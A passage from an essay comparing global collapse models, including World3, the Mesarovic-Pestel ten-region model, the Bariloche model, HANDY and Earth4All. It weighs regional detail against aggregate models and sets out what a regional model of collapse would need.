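Modelers can correct for part of this. If they estimate from real data how deaths depend on average food, the estimate already reflects that some people eat less than the average, and deaths rise gradually instead of all at once. But the correction holds only while inequality stays roughly the same, which it probably wouldn't in a crisis with export bans.

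A model that divides the world into regions can still average away some of the differences between them. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) points out that RICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy, has separate regional economies but one globally averaged temperature. Its regions therefore differ in wealth but not in how much they warm, even though high latitudes warm faster than the tropics. A later model by Yongyang Cai and colleagues has separate temperatures for the North, the Tropics and the South, and moves heat and moisture between them.

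### Ten regions and a failed scenario for South Asia

The Club of Rome wanted a second model that would treat the world as a set of interdependent regions. Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, both systems engineers, presented it in *Mankind at the Turning Point*, published in 1974. They thought that regions would probably collapse at different times and for different reasons, possibly long before the middle of the twenty-first century, rather than in a single collapse of the world system. This is an early version of the claim that collapse would be uneven. However, *Major Global Modeling Studies* reports that they expected regional collapses, without reform, to spread like falling dominoes and finally reach the rich countries.

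Their model grouped similar neighboring countries into ten regions and connected them through trade. Each region had its own population, divided into 85 age groups, and its own farms, energy supply and industry. By its creators' count, the model had more than 100,000 equations, compared with about 200 in World3. It also had levels for institutions and personal values, but the modelers did not simulate these. The user chose political decisions from a set of scenarios and the computer calculated the consequences, but a government could not fall because of a bad decision.

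The most alarming results concerned South Asia. If existing trends continued, food would become steadily more expensive and deaths from starvation would rise catastrophically. If the United States restricted its food exports to keep prices down at home, the starvation would come sooner and spread further. Two other runs compared starting a policy to stabilize South Asia's population in 1990 with starting it in 1995. The five-year delay hardly changed the total population, but it could cause up to 150 million additional child deaths.

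The catastrophe did not happen. Bangladesh had a famine in 1974, the year the book came out, and millions of South Asian children died of malnutrition and disease in the following decades. The model projected that such deaths would rise steeply, but the region's death rate among young children has fallen by more than three-quarters. India's wheat harvest more than quadrupled, the country became a major exporter of rice, and the number of children per woman there fell from about five to about two.

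Mesarovic and Pestel could answer that they had described what would happen if trends continued, and that the trends changed. That is a fair defense of the runs as a warning, but it also means nobody could have used them to predict which region would fail first. The largest breakdown of the next thirty years was in the Soviet Union, which belonged to a different region of their model, and it began as a political and economic crisis, not a famine.

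Still, the scenario was specific enough to turn out wrong, which is an advantage over World3. Regional detail makes a model easier to test, even if it doesn't make it more accurate. World3 doesn't model South Asia separately, so no event there alone could refute it.

### Political limits in the Bariloche model

Some of the strongest criticism of World3 came from Latin America. In 1970 the Club of Rome presented early results at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, where most of the audience disliked them. Critics there argued that two-thirds of humanity already lived with hunger, poor housing and disease, so only people in rich countries could think of the crisis as something in the future. They also argued that halting growth would make existing inequality permanent.

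A group at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina responded with its own model, which had four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. In each region, the model divided labor and capital among food, housing, education, other consumer goods and new equipment to raise life expectancy at birth as much as possible. It therefore shows what governments could achieve by putting basic needs first, not what they are likely to do.

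With these policies in place from 1980, Latin America could meet everyone's basic needs by the early 1990s and Africa by 2008. The group concluded that the limits that mattered were political and social, such as unequal power and how societies distributed what they produced.

But the model can't show that physical limits don't matter, because the group left them out of the calculations. A separate review of the data had convinced them that minerals, energy and pollution would not be serious obstacles in the foreseeable future. World3 had the opposite bias. It was built to study how growth would behave near a limit, so it is not surprising that it produced limits. In both cases, the assumptions already contained an important part of the conclusion.

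The results for Asia also fit the group's conclusion poorly. Even with ideal policies, Asia in the model had a serious food shortage after the turn of the century and never fully met its needs. If a region fails when its resources are distributed as well as possible, something other than politics must be holding it back. In reality, Asia did much better, partly because farmers there got far more food from the same land.

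The Bariloche model had regional differences but almost none of the links between regions that might spread a collapse or prevent one. *Major Global Modeling Studies* notes that the modelers kept trade at a fixed share of each region's economy, removed all trade deficits by 2000 and assumed complete cooperation among the countries within a region. The model could therefore show Africa succeeding even if, in reality, several African countries refused to help the rest.

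### Models that divide society by class

HANDY, short for Human and Nature Dynamics, which Safa Motesharrei and colleagues published in 2014, takes another approach to inequality. It divides a single society into commoners, who produce everything, and elites, who live on what the commoners produce. The other two variables are nature and stored wealth. Nature changes each year by

γy(λ − y) − δxy,

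where y is the present stock of nature, λ its maximum, γ a measure of how fast it regrows, x the number of commoners and δ how intensively each of them uses it. If x stays constant, nature settles at λ − δx/γ, so twice the intensity of use causes twice the loss.

In the HANDY model, a society can collapse because commoners overuse nature, but also while nature is in good condition. If elites consume many times as much as commoners, they can use up so much of the stored wealth that commoners starve, and the elites then lose the workers who fed them. Because wealth protects the elites for a while, they may see no reason to change course until it is too late.

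Later versions add random disturbances and non-renewable resources. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) subjects 1,000 copies of the same preindustrial society to random disturbances. When people used nature at four to five and a half times the optimal rate, more than 40% or more than 60% of the copies had collapsed by year 1,000, depending on the rate. Collapses began to be more common before year 500. At much lower rates of use, no copies collapsed. In *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), the population sometimes recovers briefly and then collapses permanently, even though some non-renewable resources remain.

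The runs with random disturbances contain no regions, but they are relevant to why regions might collapse at different times. All 1,000 societies started with the same population and resources and followed the same rules, yet some collapsed centuries before others and many survived. If two real countries collapse at different times, the one that lasted longer may have had better luck rather than better institutions.

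Kessous's *Integrating the Social Dimension into World3* combined the two approaches by dividing World3's population into three income groups with different levels of consumption. Making the whole population richer caused ecological collapse to happen earlier. Unlike a model with one average income, this kind of model can distinguish rich people from poor people. But it puts poor farmers in Bangladesh and Bolivia in the same group, so it can't represent a flood that ruins farmers in one country and spares those in the other.

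### Earth4All and other recent regional models

Earth4All, which the Club of Rome and its partners launched for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, is an attempt to account for both place and inequality. Nebel and colleagues describe it as a response to the excessive averaging in World3. It has regions and a measure of social tension, and it puts more emphasis on climate change. Its two main scenarios no longer include a sudden worldwide collapse. In *Too Little Too Late*, well-being declines over time as climate damage and social tension grow, while in *Giant Leap* large reforms stop the decline.

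A gradual decline in world well-being doesn't mean that every country would decline gradually. Some could fall quickly while others held steady, and regional results are needed to know whether they would.

The project has also produced national versions, including *Earth4All: Argentina*, which the Club of Rome announced in April 2026 and describes as a diagnosis of the country's problems and a road map for sustainable development. A national study can take account of local conditions that a ten-region model would average away. But it usually has to treat the rest of the world as given, so it is poorly suited to showing what would happen if Argentina's main trading partners were also in trouble. *What is required for a post-growth model?* (2025) similarly argues that researchers need to model countries with different positions in the world economy together, because when one country stops pursuing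 economic growth, the change affects other countries and depends on them.

Other teams have divided the world into a small number of regions. FeliX, a global model from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, started with world averages and now has a version with five regions. IIASA's *The Regionalized Version of FeliX* explains that the aim was to include the main geographic and economic differences without the detail of larger models. The developers fully regionalized five modules first, including population and education.

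*Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) uses only two regions, with separate populations, economies and natural resources, connected by trade and migration. The paper describes this as the coarsest possible way to include the inequalities of the world system. Two regions are still enough to represent one society failing while another survives, which no single-region model can do.

### The case for a single world

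Donella Meadows defended small models in *Groping in the Dark*, and her reasons are still good. She wrote that a general-purpose model soon becomes so complicated that even its makers can't follow it, and that a wise policymaker shouldn't accept its results on faith. People could learn how World3 worked, run it on their own computers and say exactly which assumption they rejected, as many of its critics did.

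The number of unknown values grows quickly with the number of regions. World3 has at least the 35 adjustable parameters that Nebel and colleagues selected. If each region needs 35 and every region can affect every other one through trade, migration, finance and energy, the count looks like this:

| Regions | Parameters inside regions | Parameters for links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
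| 2 | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| 10 | 350 | 360 | 710 |
| 20 | 700 | 1,520 | 2,220 |

This assumes one parameter for each kind of link in each direction, which is optimistic. Fifty years of data were not enough to give World3 a believable labor force, and they would be even less adequate for estimating 710 parameters. Modelers would have to guess many of them, and a colored map of the results could make the guesses look like knowledge. When the US military adapted Mesarovic and Pestel's model in the early 1980s, it planned to divide the model's regions further, but many of the smaller areas lacked reliable data.

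Regional detail can also crowd out other important things. Mesarovic and Pestel planned an environmental sector for their ten-region model but left it out of the finished version. Meadows and colleagues compared seven global models and found that only two included pollution. One of these was World3, the only model of the seven that didn't divide the world into regions. A regional model that leaves out pollution is not obviously better for studying collapse than a global model that includes it.

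Greater detail doesn't reliably improve forecasts either. *Early systems change necessary for catalyzing long-term sustainability in a post-2030 agenda* (2020), which uses the global version of FeliX, describes the link between a model's sophistication and its accuracy as tenuous. It also says that global models are often hard to apply locally because conditions vary so much from place to place.

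A world total is also the right measure for some quantities. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a ton emitted in Germany warms Mali as much as a ton emitted in Mali. Aggregate models are useful for explaining why delays cause overshoot, whatever the exact date. Mesarovic and Pestel reached broadly the same conclusions about growth and delay as the World3 team, although their model looked completely different.

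These are good reasons to use an aggregate model for questions about the whole world, but not for questions about differences between regions. A national average temperature may require fewer weather stations, but that doesn't make it a good forecast for one town.

### What a sound regional model would need

Donella Meadows wasn't sure whether the ages of the population mattered in World3, so she built four versions, with 1, 4, 15 and 65 age groups. She used the one with four groups, which was detailed enough for the model's purpose. Modelers could choose the number of regions the same way, starting with two and adding more only if that changes the timing or outcome of a collapse.

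A regional model of collapse would need to group countries by what makes societies fail. Most existing models group them by continent, culture or income. When Sri Lanka ran out of money for fuel in 2022, India was stable enough to help rescue it. Both belong to South Asia, so a model with one average for that region would have shown neither the failure nor the rescue. Grouping countries by how much food they import, how long their reserves would last and how well their governments work would separate the two countries. Somalia and Somaliland would also need separate entries, even though most maps show them as one country.

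A model of collapse would have to let the links between regions change during a crisis. In the Bariloche model, trade stayed at a fixed share. A better model would account for the possibility that exporters may stop selling when they are short of food, lenders may withdraw, and regions may refuse entry to migrants. It would also include shocks that can strike several regions at once and estimate how often they do. Otherwise its regions would be too independent, and it would make collapse look uneven by assumption, just as World3 makes it look simultaneous.

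Government would be the hardest part to model. None of the seven models that Meadows and colleagues compared included violence within countries, the probability of war or political stability. If collapse means losing security, law and basic supplies, those models left out the first two. A better model would track all three separately, because a state can lose one and keep another, as Venezuela did. It would also let the ability to cope rise as people learn and fall as the government runs out of money. Researchers have some evidence for such relationships, including the forecasts of political crises described earlier, but it covers only a few years ahead.

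Luck alone can separate the collapses of identical societies by centuries, so models should give probabilities rather than dates. Giving one region a 20% chance of collapse by 2050 and another a 5% chance would be less dramatic than drawing a curve that peaks in 2026, but more honest about what the modelers know.

Finally, the model should be able to predict regional events that its makers did not use to build it. The Soviet successor states would be a good test. The six compared earlier lost about 43% of their output on average, and predicting that figure for all six would have produced an average error of about 14 percentage points. A regional model given data up to 1989 would need a smaller error to justify its extra parameters.
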